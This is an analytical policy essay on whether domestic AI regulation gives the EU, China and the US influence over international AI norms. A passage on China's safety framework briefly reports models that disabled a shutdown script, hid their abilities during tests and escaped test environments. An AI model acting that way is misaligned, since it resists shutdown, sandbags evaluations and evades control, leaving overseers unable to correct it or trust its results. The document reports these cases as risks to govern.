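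Even if the understanding is real, it provides little support for the idea that American rules persuaded China. Trump's government had refused to sign the A Coruña declaration in February, so Beijing had recent evidence that Washington's interest in such norms was inconsistent. A shared fear of losing control of powerful AI, or a wish on both sides for a friendly summit, would explain the agreement as well as any American example.

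### Joiners and capability holders

| Commitment | States that joined | Which of the United States, China and Russia joined |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | 38 | United States |
| Hague call to action, 2023 | About 60 | United States and China |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | 58 | United States |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | About 60 | United States |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | 2 | United States and China |
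| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | 35 | None |

Only one of the four states that have destroyed a satellite with a missile is among the 38 that have made the anti-satellite pledge. The 58 endorsements of the Political Declaration matter more, because far more countries can build or buy weapons that use AI, and several of the endorsing states have advanced arms industries. Even so, American rules on autonomous weapons did not lead either of the country's main rivals to endorse the Declaration. China joined only the Hague call to action and the Lima statement, which called for little beyond what China was already willing to do.

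If China and Russia did accept limits on autonomous weapons, other governments would find it very hard to check whether they were complying. Trackers on the ground can detect the debris from an anti-satellite test, but a drone that chooses its own target can look the same from the outside as one that a person steers. The difference may be a software setting that the drone's owner can change between flights.

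## The European Union's AI Act

A company cannot easily hide a civilian AI product from regulators, because it has to offer the product to customers. The European Union has about 450 million potential customers but very few companies that build frontier AI. In 2024 it became the first large jurisdiction to adopt a comprehensive law on AI. The European Commission claims on its *AI Act* page that the law "positions Europe to play a leading role globally".

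The EU gave up little frontier AI development by passing the Act. Europe's best-known developer, Mistral AI in France, is much smaller than its American competitors, so the strictest duties fall mainly on foreign companies. European businesses stood to pay more for the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) reports that the Commission estimated those rules would add at most 6–10% to the cost of developing such a system, and that a study the Commission had ordered put the figure as high as 17%.

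### What the Act requires of general-purpose models

The Commission's April 2021 proposal would have regulated AI by use. It would have banned a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and required checks before sale for systems with high-risk uses. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, did not fit this approach because people could use one model for almost anything. Legislators therefore added rules for general-purpose models, according to *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a report from CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft.

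Every company that provides a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks the Commission has in mind.

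The Act leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer writes down in advance how much risk it will accept, tests each model against those limits, and holds the model back if it fails. The developer sends the results to the AI Office, a department of the Commission, and usually has to let outside evaluators test the model. If a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, the developer has two days to tell the AI Office. Developers have to publish only summaries, and only where they would help to manage the risk, so foreign governments cannot easily judge how strictly the EU applies its own standard.

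The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the Commission's new powers to evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission used the mildest of these powers first. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that on 29 August it sent binding requests for information. Some concerned the safety of advanced models, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries. The duty to publish them is simple and had by then applied for a year. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what they had changed afterwards, according to Uuk (2026)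 in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. By then, campaigners were urging it to move on to evaluations and fines.

The AI Office may struggle to enforce the Act. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A panel of 60 independent experts supports them (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*), but the AI Office still relies heavily on what developers declare about their own models.

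### The two forms of the Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the EU's influence on companies and governments elsewhere. Her main recent example was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law of 2018. Many websites gave Americans the same control over their data as Europeans. This is a *de facto* effect, in which companies follow EU rules in places that do not require them. Several governments also passed similar laws. This is a *de jure* effect, in which other governments adopt rules influenced by the EU's.

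Siegmann and Anderljung set out five conditions that make a de facto effect more likely. The European market must be large enough that companies stay in it, and the rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. Regulators need the skill to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them. Customers must keep buying the product when compliance makes it more expensive or worse. Finally, making two versions must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere.

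An invented example shows how the last condition works. A company earns 100 outside the EU with its compliant version and spends 3 on compliance there, so it keeps 97. A second version without the European safeguards would earn 102 there but cost 10 to maintain, leaving 92, so the company sells the compliant version everywhere. If the second version cost only 2 to maintain, the company would keep 100 by selling it outside the EU, and the European rule would affect only the version sold in the EU.

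Requiring safety tests before release would probably affect users outside the EU too, because a developer trains one expensive model for the whole world. Other measures can be limited to Europeans, such as a notice telling users that they are talking to a chatbot. A company can also withhold its product from the EU. Meta's licence for Llama 4, a family of models released in 2025, does not give people and companies based in the EU the rights to use them.

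Siegmann and Anderljung describe four channels for the de jure effect: voluntary imitation, international negotiation, lobbying by companies that want their local competitors bound by the same rules, and rewards or pressure from the EU, such as trade terms.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" tentatively forecast that parts of the Act would have both a de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules outside the EU, and a de jure effect, in which other governments copy those rules. It predicted that the de facto effect would be strongest for high-risk products from large American companies, and likely for some general-purpose models if the law came to cover them. It also predicted that other governments would copy the Act most readily if they traded heavily with the EU or had no large AI companies to object, and that the US federal government was much less likely to do so.

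### Which developers signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and, according to Outlook Business, considered the rules on transparency and copyright harmful. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, three leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

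Meta refused to sign the Code. Euronews (2025) reported that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act if it offers its models in the EU, but it has to show compliance another way.

Companies that signed the EU code of practice could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. A company that already has to follow the law could therefore sign just to make inspections easier, even if it does not admire European policy.

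### Did any developer change its practice worldwide?

The main American developers had adopted much of what the Code requires before it existed. Anthropic published a policy linking dangerous capabilities to precautions in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The Code draws on these policies, so at first the companies influenced Brussels.

Meta's conduct also makes the Code look less important. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety policies. Meta published its policy in February 2025, five months before it rejected the Code.

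xAI is a better candidate for European influence. It released a draft policy in February 2025 and finished it that August, a few weeks after signing the safety chapter. But it had already made the promise in Seoul and was late in keeping it. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish such policies since January 2026, so it will be harder still to credit the EU with later improvements.

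There is thus no clear case of a developer changing its safety practice worldwide because of the Code. Smaller changes may have gone unnoticed. If a developer tests a model more thoroughly to satisfy the AI Office, users in the United States and India get the better-tested model too, but the reports that would reveal this go to the AI Office and are mostly not published.

The public evidence about companies in general is weaker than it appears from the headlines. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. Of the companies that cited it, 47% have their headquarters outside the EU. That is roughly 100 companies, or about 3% of the sample, and around a third of them are American.

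Hajdari writes that these companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but many probably do have one. The Act covers any company that sells AI systems in the EU or whose systems produce results that people use there. A Californian firm that cites the law may be complying only for its European customers. A de facto effect would require the firm to follow the Act for its customers in Texas too, which the study does not establish.

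The forecast about high-risk products is still untested, because the duties that Siegmann and Anderljung thought most likely to change products abroad will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Laws that resemble the Act

South Korea and Vietnam have passed broad AI laws since the EU did, and Brazil's Senate has passed a bill. Japan chose a different kind of law.

| Country | Closest resemblance to the Act | Clearest difference |
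|---|---|---|
| South Korea, law in force since January 2026 | Extra duties for AI in fields such as hiring, lending and medicine, and for models above a computing threshold | No banned uses; a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Vietnam, law in force since March 2026 | Tiers of risk, with checks on high-risk systems before use | Bans on harmful content extend to threats to national security and public order |
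| Brazil, bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 | Banned uses, high-risk uses and separate rules for general-purpose models | Developers must pay copyright holders for material used in training |
| Japan, law passed in May 2025 | Government can investigate harmful uses of AI | No banned uses, risk tiers or fines |

Brazil offers the best evidence of copying. A commission of legal experts drafted its bill in 2022, when only the European Commission's 2021 proposal and some amendments to it were available. Much like the proposal, the bill banned subliminal techniques that lead people to harm themselves, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, and social scoring by public authorities. The EU's final law extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, but the Brazilian bill of 2023 still applied it only to the state. Shared concern about social scoring would not explain why the Brazilian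 bill limited the ban in the same way as an early European draft.

Vietnam's law also bans the use of AI to exploit vulnerable groups, and it divides responsibility among developers, providers and deployers in terms similar to the EU's. Its bans on content that endangers national security or public order fit the government's existing control of speech. Vietnam needed no prompting from the EU to adapt foreign rules to local practice in this way, which Acharya calls localisation.

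The Korean law has more mixed origins. Korean legislators had been proposing AI bills since 2020, before the Commission published its draft. The law's main category is "high-impact" AI, the term used in a failed Canadian bill, whereas the EU's term is "high-risk". The law's threshold for safety duties is 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's and the same as in an executive order President Biden issued in 2023. Korean officials nevertheless described their country as the second in the world to pass a comprehensive law, after the EU, so the EU was plainly their point of comparison.

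South Korea copied the Act's structure and accepted the European idea that some uses of AI need special rules, but it did not adopt the penalties that make the Act hard for a company to ignore. A fine of $20,000 would not trouble a large AI company, and the government also promised not to impose fines for at least a year.

Japan's law asks companies to cooperate with the government and relies on official guidance and publicity to get them to comply. CERRE finds a similar preference for voluntary rules in Britain, Canada and Singapore. Japan had shown an interest in AI safety by leading the Group of Seven rich democracies in writing a voluntary code for advanced AI in 2023. It had also watched the EU legislate for four years before choosing its own approach.

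The GDPR gave such countries a stronger reason to imitate the EU than the AI Act does. The Commission can declare a foreign privacy law adequate, which lets companies move personal data to that country freely, and Japan and South Korea have both obtained this status. The AI Act offers no similar reward to governments that copy it. Siegmann and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that this channel would matter little for AI, and so far they appear to be right.

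### The Council of Europe's convention

The EU also helped to write an AI treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 members and is separate from the EU. The convention obliges governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has no list of banned uses and no specific duties for frontier models.

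The EU, Britain, Israel, Norway and the United States were among those that signed the convention on the first day. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, and Switzerland that March. A year after it opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it. It needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe.

During the negotiations, the United States pressed for the option not to apply the treaty's terms directly to private companies. The final text lets each government either apply the terms to companies or use "other appropriate measures" to deal with them. It also exempts activities that protect national security. The Biden administration won this flexibility without a comprehensive AI law at home, while the EU had just finished the strictest one in the world. Washington had leverage because its companies built most of the technology, so other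 negotiators wanted the United States to sign.

### American objections and the Omnibus

American critics treat European digital rules as a trade barrier. ITIF, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, argues in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* that compliance takes engineers away from building AI, while Chinese competitors carry no comparable burden at home. The paper's figures mostly concern laws other than the AI Act. For instance, Meta's 590,000 hours of engineering work went into complying with the Digital Markets Act, which limits the power of large online platforms.

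The Trump administration has made similar complaints. Bertuzzi reported that it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, Trump said the EU was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). His remarks concerned a different law, but officials deciding whether to fine OpenAI under the AI Act would have to expect the same reaction.

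In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in 2026. The package postponed most duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It left the main duties for general-purpose models in place and added a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent.

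American pressure probably encouraged the delay, but Europeans had their own reasons for it. The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European industry, and some politicians in France and Germany agreed.

The EU delayed the duties that would have cost its own businesses most and kept those that fall mainly on American developers. This weakens the case that the Act is a costly signal, because a foreign official could reasonably conclude that Europe is stricter when the costs fall on others. However, the rules for general-purpose AI did not depend on the missing standards, and they also address the gravest risks.

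### Whether the delay changed other countries' plans

Mondaq's *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out* places the postponement in a wider retreat that includes Canada, Colorado and Britain, and argues that the pattern is too consistent to be a coincidence. The retreat is hard to blame on the EU, however, because it began before the Commission proposed the Omnibus. Canada's bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament, and Colorado first delayed its own European-style law that August.

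Most countries with AI laws in progress went ahead with them. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law in December 2025, three weeks after the Commission proposed the delay. South Korea's law took effect on schedule in January 2026, and the government had announced its grace period for fines before the Omnibus appeared. The European delay may have given undecided governments a reason to wait, but these decisions are not evidence of that.

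### Has the Brussels effect faded?

Mok argues in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that the effect is weaker for AI than it was for online services. Governments now want domestic companies to build models trained in their own languages, so they hesitate to burden those companies with foreign rules. The United States and China are competing through subsidies and export controls, which is harder for the EU because its member states keep separate industrial policies.

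The opposite case, that the AI Act will become a global default, rests on the size of the EU market and the reach of the law. The Brussels Times opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* cites fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches and the difficulty of running separate compliance systems for different markets. It also acknowledges that American firms have responded to earlier EU laws by making special versions for Europe. Companies would do this when a second version is cheap, and the precedent weakens the prediction of a global default.

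Mok is more persuasive about governments than about companies. The EU can still make almost every large American developer answer its questions, but the expectation that other governments would pass laws of similar strength, as many did on privacy, has faded. The privacy comparison slightly overstates the EU's past influence, because the GDPR built on a 1995 European directive that other countries had already been imitating for decades.

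### Credibility or market access

The EU's influence on companies comes almost entirely from access to its market. Developers signed the Code to make it easier to keep selling in Europe, and those with little business there did not sign. Neither group had to believe that the EU was sincere about safety.

Market access does not explain which governments copied the Act. Brazil and Vietnam depend much less on the European market than Britain and Switzerland do, yet they borrowed more from the Act. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected Europe's nearest trading partners to imitate it most closely. Britain has no comprehensive AI law, and in February 2025 the Swiss government decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention and adapt existing laws instead of copying the Act. British and Swiss exporters can follow the Act without their governments' help, which may be why those governments felt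 little need to copy it.

The governments that borrowed from the Act were using a detailed draft that was available when they needed one, as other countries had used the American rules on recombinant DNA. They had to think the text was useful, whether or not they believed the EU would keep its word. The Omnibus offers a rough check on this. It was a visible European retreat and should have put off governments that cared mainly about the EU's resolve, but it did not stop Vietnam.

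Credibility should matter most when the EU asks a capability holder to accept limits. The Commission has been doing this through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations but has failed to win over Trump, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. After the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, saw a new chance to discuss global rules with American legislators. If they prove more receptive, the election will be the reason, since the European law had already been in force for more than two years.

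## China's AI rules and its diplomacy

China has both binding AI rules and several leading developers, unlike the European Union, which has a strict AI law but few companies that build frontier models. China's case can therefore help show whether a state with leading AI developers gains influence abroad by regulating them. Because censorship is one of the main purposes of the Chinese rules, the case also tests whether other governments care about a state's reasons for regulating AI or only about whether it regulates.

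### What Chinese companies must do

The Interim Measures for Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Before launching a service to the public, a company must assess the service's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The output must reflect "core socialist values", according to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026).

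A technical standard, TC260-003, sets out the assessment. The developer samples 4,000 items from each source of training data and rejects the source if more than 5% of them contain "illegal and negative" information. The developer also needs a set of questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is asked. It may refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which covers subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so a model that refuses everything fails. After launch, the company must suspend users who keep trying to get forbidden answers.

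Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

China's newest binding AI rules cover services that imitate a person, such as companion apps. The internet regulator and four other agencies published them in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists emotional dependency and psychological harm among the dangers the rules address. Providers must promptly identify security risks to users, respond to them, and make it easy for users to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. California's law on companion chatbots had been in force since January, and Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, calls China the latest jurisdiction to act on this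 problem.

These rules make Chinese companies do real work, but they are weak evidence of what China would do about frontier AI. The Communist Party controlled online speech long before ChatGPT, and it would probably have extended that control to chatbots whether or not it meant to honour an international safety agreement.

The rules also leave out much of the AI that China exports. Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, says that releasing a model this way may not clearly count as providing a service to the public. A company in Nairobi can run a Chinese model without registering it in Beijing or labelling the model's output.

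Some of the censorship remains in the model even when it is used abroad. Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. Removing the basic filters from a downloaded copy does not remove the political slant, because the slant comes from the training data. A Chinese rule thus affects foreign users whose governments never accepted it, but this is a change in a product, not an international norm.

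### The voluntary safety framework

China's main document on the most serious AI risks, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, is not binding. The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published it on 14 September 2026. The framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems. It also warns that models may begin to improve themselves faster than people can foresee or control.

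Under the framework, developers should check safety during training but, as Zhao points out, outside evaluators have no enforceable right of access. It also lists innovation as the first priority. The inspection powers in the Interim Measures apply only when a company offers a service to the public, so a developer could train a dangerous model for internal use without triggering them.

China may introduce binding rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. A policy issued in May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety, according to Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'*. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, says it would be the world's first such standard.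 If he is right, China could soon have a better example to offer than its rules on chatbots. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law was less significant, because it mentioned AI without creating binding obligations for developers.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework grew partly out of its diplomacy, whereas advocates of leading by example usually expect domestic rules to come first. TC260 wrote the first version in September 2024 to implement an initiative that China had already announced internationally, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). In a 2026 speech, Xi called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Version 3.0 of the framework repeats this list in the same order.

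The framework also contains foreign policy. It lists export controls by "individual countries" as a security risk because they can cut off supplies of chips and software. According to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a South Korean commentary, the framework's principles for trustworthy AI include respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides. A foreign government could easily read these passages more as complaints about the United States than as commitments by China.

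### Four proposals to other governments

China has made four main proposals abroad, and they contain little of what it requires at home.

| Proposal | What it mainly offers | What it takes from China's domestic rules | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | Equal rights to develop AI, respect for sovereignty | Testing according to risk, in general terms | Not open for signature |
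| General Assembly resolution on capacity-building, 2024 | Help with skills, infrastructure and access | Nothing specific | Adopted without a vote, with more than 140 co-sponsors |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Access to technology, common standards, open-source AI | Nothing specific yet | At least 37 signatories |
| Central role for the United Nations | A voice for states without leading AI companies | Nothing specific | No separate count |

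Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two months after the Interim Measures took effect. It calls for human control of AI and for testing systems according to their risk. It also says companies selling AI abroad should respect the buyer's sovereignty and laws, and it opposes using technological monopolies and coercive measures to disrupt supply. China was defending each government's right to regulate AI as it likes, including through censorship, rather than asking others to copy its registration system.

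China's General Assembly resolution of July 2024 urged richer countries to help poorer ones build the skills and infrastructure to use AI, and the United States co-sponsored it. An American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI had passed that March, also without a vote and with more than 120 co-sponsors. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that China was one of them. China had binding national rules and the United States had no comprehensive AI law, yet their resolutions won nearly the same support. Neither resolution was binding, so the comparison is weak evidence of how states would respond to a request for restraint.

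China followed its resolution with a capacity-building plan for developing countries, which it presented at the UN that September. In July 2025 it proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The RCC, which coordinates communications policy among former Soviet states, says in its announcement *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO aims to expand cooperation, widen access to AI and promote safe and ethical systems. WAICO's main functions include aligning technical standards and supporting open-source AI. Chinese rules could later spread through those standards, but joining WAICO did not mean endorsing those rules.

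Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, bringing the total to 37, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). That is close to the number of states that have joined the American anti-satellite pledge, and well short of a third of the world's governments. Many others were interested enough to attend the AI conference that opened the day after the first signing, but did not sign at once. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations were there.

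China also wants the United Nations to lead AI governance, which appeals to states that have a vote in the General Assembly but no frontier developer. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the members of a scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The vote shows broad support for UN work on AI, but many of the 117 would have supported it without any Chinese campaign. China may also expect to do well at the UN. Geopolitical Monitor argues that Beijing seeks to use multilateral bodies to establish its own preferences, partly by shaping technical standards early.

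### Southeast Asia, Africa and Central Asia

The best evidence that Chinese standards are spreading comes from Southeast Asia. Wong and Fedasiuk report that China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and is helping to translate Chinese technical standards as a reference for ASEAN. In September 2025, China and ASEAN agreed to launch an AI safety network and to pursue a joint plan modelled on China's strategy for encouraging AI use. The plan extends a Chinese domestic policy abroad, but that policy promotes AI instead of restricting it.

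ASEAN wrote its own voluntary, business-friendly guide to AI governance in 2024. Laos and Indonesia were among the founders of WAICO, and Brunei and Vietnam signed two weeks later. Seven months before signing, Vietnam had passed an AI law that borrowed from the European Union's, so joining a Chinese organisation did not require its government to prefer Chinese rules.

Kazakhstan is a similar case. It co-founded WAICO, as did Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, but its AI law of November 2025 classifies systems by risk and bans manipulative techniques and social scoring, much as the EU's AI Act does. The law also requires labels on AI-generated content, but Chinese and EU law both require them, so we can't tell from this rule which one Kazakhstan followed.

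Some African states were among WAICO's founders, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government, and Togo, Tanzania and Sudan joined at the end of July. Togo sent its minister for digital transformation to sign, which suggests that its interest was practical as well as diplomatic. The African Union's continental AI strategy, adopted in 2024, stressed development, skills and investment, so African governments wanted much of what WAICO offers before it existed.

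Counting similar laws can easily exaggerate Chinese influence. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, mostly from 2023 and 2024, including government policies and company papers. They found at least moderate overlap in every major risk category they examined except privacy. Given this overlap, a third country's mention of transparency or reliability is poor evidence that it copied either country. Adopting a rule as specific as China's 5% limit on forbidden training data would be much better evidence.

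### Do the domestic rules lend weight to the diplomacy?

Chinese officials and experts say China has earned the right to be heard on AI governance. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) reports that on 15 September 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for a global framework and cited China's continued work on laws and ethics and the new safety framework. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts believe their country has a fairly comprehensive system for governing AI while the United States lacks even a basic federal one, and that some ask why Washington keeps presenting itself as the leader on safety.

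The domestic rules protect China from one charge of hypocrisy, because it does regulate its own AI companies. They have also impressed some people abroad. An article in Just Security recommends that the United States learn from the rules on human-like services and treat emotional dependency as a risk at every age. The OhmyNews commentary uses China's framework to argue that South Korea should define the dangers of AI agents for itself. Neither writer speaks for a government, but their interest in the content of particular rules looks more like persuasion than a signature in Shanghai does.

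The other explanation for other governments' support for China is that it offers things they want. Wong and Fedasiuk estimate that Chinese companies' investments and contracts in foreign digital infrastructure since 2017 total over $22 billion across 106 countries. A government might adopt Chinese-style rules simply because Chinese consultants advise the ministry and Huawei built its data centre. Many states in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America are likewise attracted for practical reasons, according to Geopolitical Monitor, because China offers finance, complete systems and ready-made templates for governing those systems. At a September 2026 summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies, Xi offered open-source AI, a cloud platform and training for engineers, according to Sinocism's *Xi's India trip; US-China and AI; MSS head on AI*.

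Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to compete harder in AI governance, so they have some reason to stress the threat, and much of what they say about the spread of rules is a forecast. They expect that if other countries adopt Chinese-style rules, American companies will have to choose between building a separate censored version for each country, leaving the market, and accepting the censorship. Their Chinese competitors would already comply. In a small market, leaving might be cheapest, and Chinese suppliers would then benefit from the rule even if no one thought it was a good one.

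Censorship alone may attract some governments. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Laos restrict speech and have an interest in a principle that shields such restrictions from foreign criticism. But this cannot explain every signature, since Dominica, a small Caribbean democracy, also joined.

The timing suggests that governments joined WAICO more for material benefits than out of admiration for China's safety rules. Most of China's binding rules were in place by 2025, but governments joined in large numbers when China offered them an organisation with practical benefits. Version 3.0 of the safety framework came out six weeks after the 37th signature, so it cannot have attracted any of these states. Earlier versions could have, since the first already gave frontier risks considerable attention, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. The timing is only circumstantial evidence, because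 there was no organisation to join before July 2026. Announcements of the signing give WAICO's purpose but not each member's reasons for joining. Records of cabinet or parliamentary debates in Jakarta or Astana would be better evidence of those reasons.

China may soon provide a better test of the two explanations. In October 2026 it introduced export controls on AI, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* described as "not the end of open weight". If China did restrict foreign access to its best models while tightening its safety rules, governments that had joined for the technology would lose interest, and any that valued China's example would have more reason to follow it.

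### The response from Washington

China's AI rules have not led the United States, the other leading AI power, to accept the norms China promotes. When Trump and Xi met in November 2026, Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). By then the two governments had begun a dialogue on AI, but the United States had not joined WAICO.

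American critics doubt that Beijing means what it says. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes their fear that China will use talks mainly to complain about export controls. Foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation at the first round of official AI talks, held in Geneva in 2024, and the round achieved little. Letting outside evaluators examine a Chinese lab's training runs might resolve this doubt in a way that rules on chatbot content cannot, because it would reveal information that Beijing could otherwise hide.

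When American AI executives called in September 2026 for slower frontier development, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). Beijing had a reason to object besides any wish to race ahead, since Amodei's version of the proposal, as Zhao notes, also included blocking chip sales to China to preserve the American lead. Trump opposed a slowdown too. Before the September summit, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was also China's position.

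## American rules for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

While China kept adding to its AI rules, the United States adopted federal measures on frontier AI in 2023, withdrew the main one in January 2025 and brought back a weaker version in June 2026. If the American measures gave Washington influence abroad, the international efforts it supported should have weakened after the withdrawal.

### Company promises and the G7 code

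On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises at the White House. Before releasing a model, they would have their own staff and outside experts look for ways to misuse it. They would also protect their models against theft, share what they learned about risks, and make it easy for outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated content, publish what their models could and could not do, study harms such as bias, and use AI to address problems such as cancer. Eight more companies joined in September.

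The promises were voluntary, so they do not count as domestic adoption, but they still had influence abroad. The Biden administration had consulted 20 other governments about them, and in October the Group of Seven finished a Japanese-led voluntary code for advanced AI. Each of the eight promises has a counterpart among the code's eleven actions, and some of the wording is close. For example, the companies had promised to help with "society's greatest challenges", and the code asks developers to work on "the world's greatest challenges".

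The G7 had begun this work in May, two months before the White House event, so the United States did not originate the code. But it probably supplied much of the content, despite having no binding rule at home. Its partners had little reason to resist, since most of the companies concerned were American and had already agreed.

### Biden's executive order

Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 published its code and two days before the first AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. The order used a Korean War law on defence production to require companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, share the results of their safety tests and explain how they protected the model from theft. A company could still release a model that had done badly in the tests.

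Kamala Harris said that the administration intended its actions at home to serve as a model for international action, so the order is a fair test of whether domestic standards give a state influence over international norms. But the order gave other governments little evidence of American commitment. Probably no existing model had passed the threshold, and the companies mainly faced paperwork. Foreign governments would also have known that a later president could cancel the order with a signature.

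The order came too late to have much effect on the Bletchley summit. Britain had announced the meeting in June, and diplomats had largely settled the text of its declaration by the end of October. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It contained no request for governments to restrain their companies.

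Other governments took up the order's language more readily than its duties. The order's title referred to "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase the White House had already used for the company promises. The same three adjectives appear in the title of the American resolution that the General Assembly adopted in March 2024 with China as a co-sponsor. The resolution set no reporting duty or threshold, so governments could support it without taking on new obligations.

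At least one foreign government used the threshold. South Korean officials wrote the same figure into a decree they drafted in 2025, after Washington had revoked the order, so they evidently found it useful whether or not the United States still applied it.

### The AI safety institutes

The AI safety institute, another idea from this period, required no legislation, and governments copied it much more widely. Such an institute is a public body whose technical staff test advanced models and develop better tests. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced the first one on 26 October 2023, and Harris announced an American one six days later.

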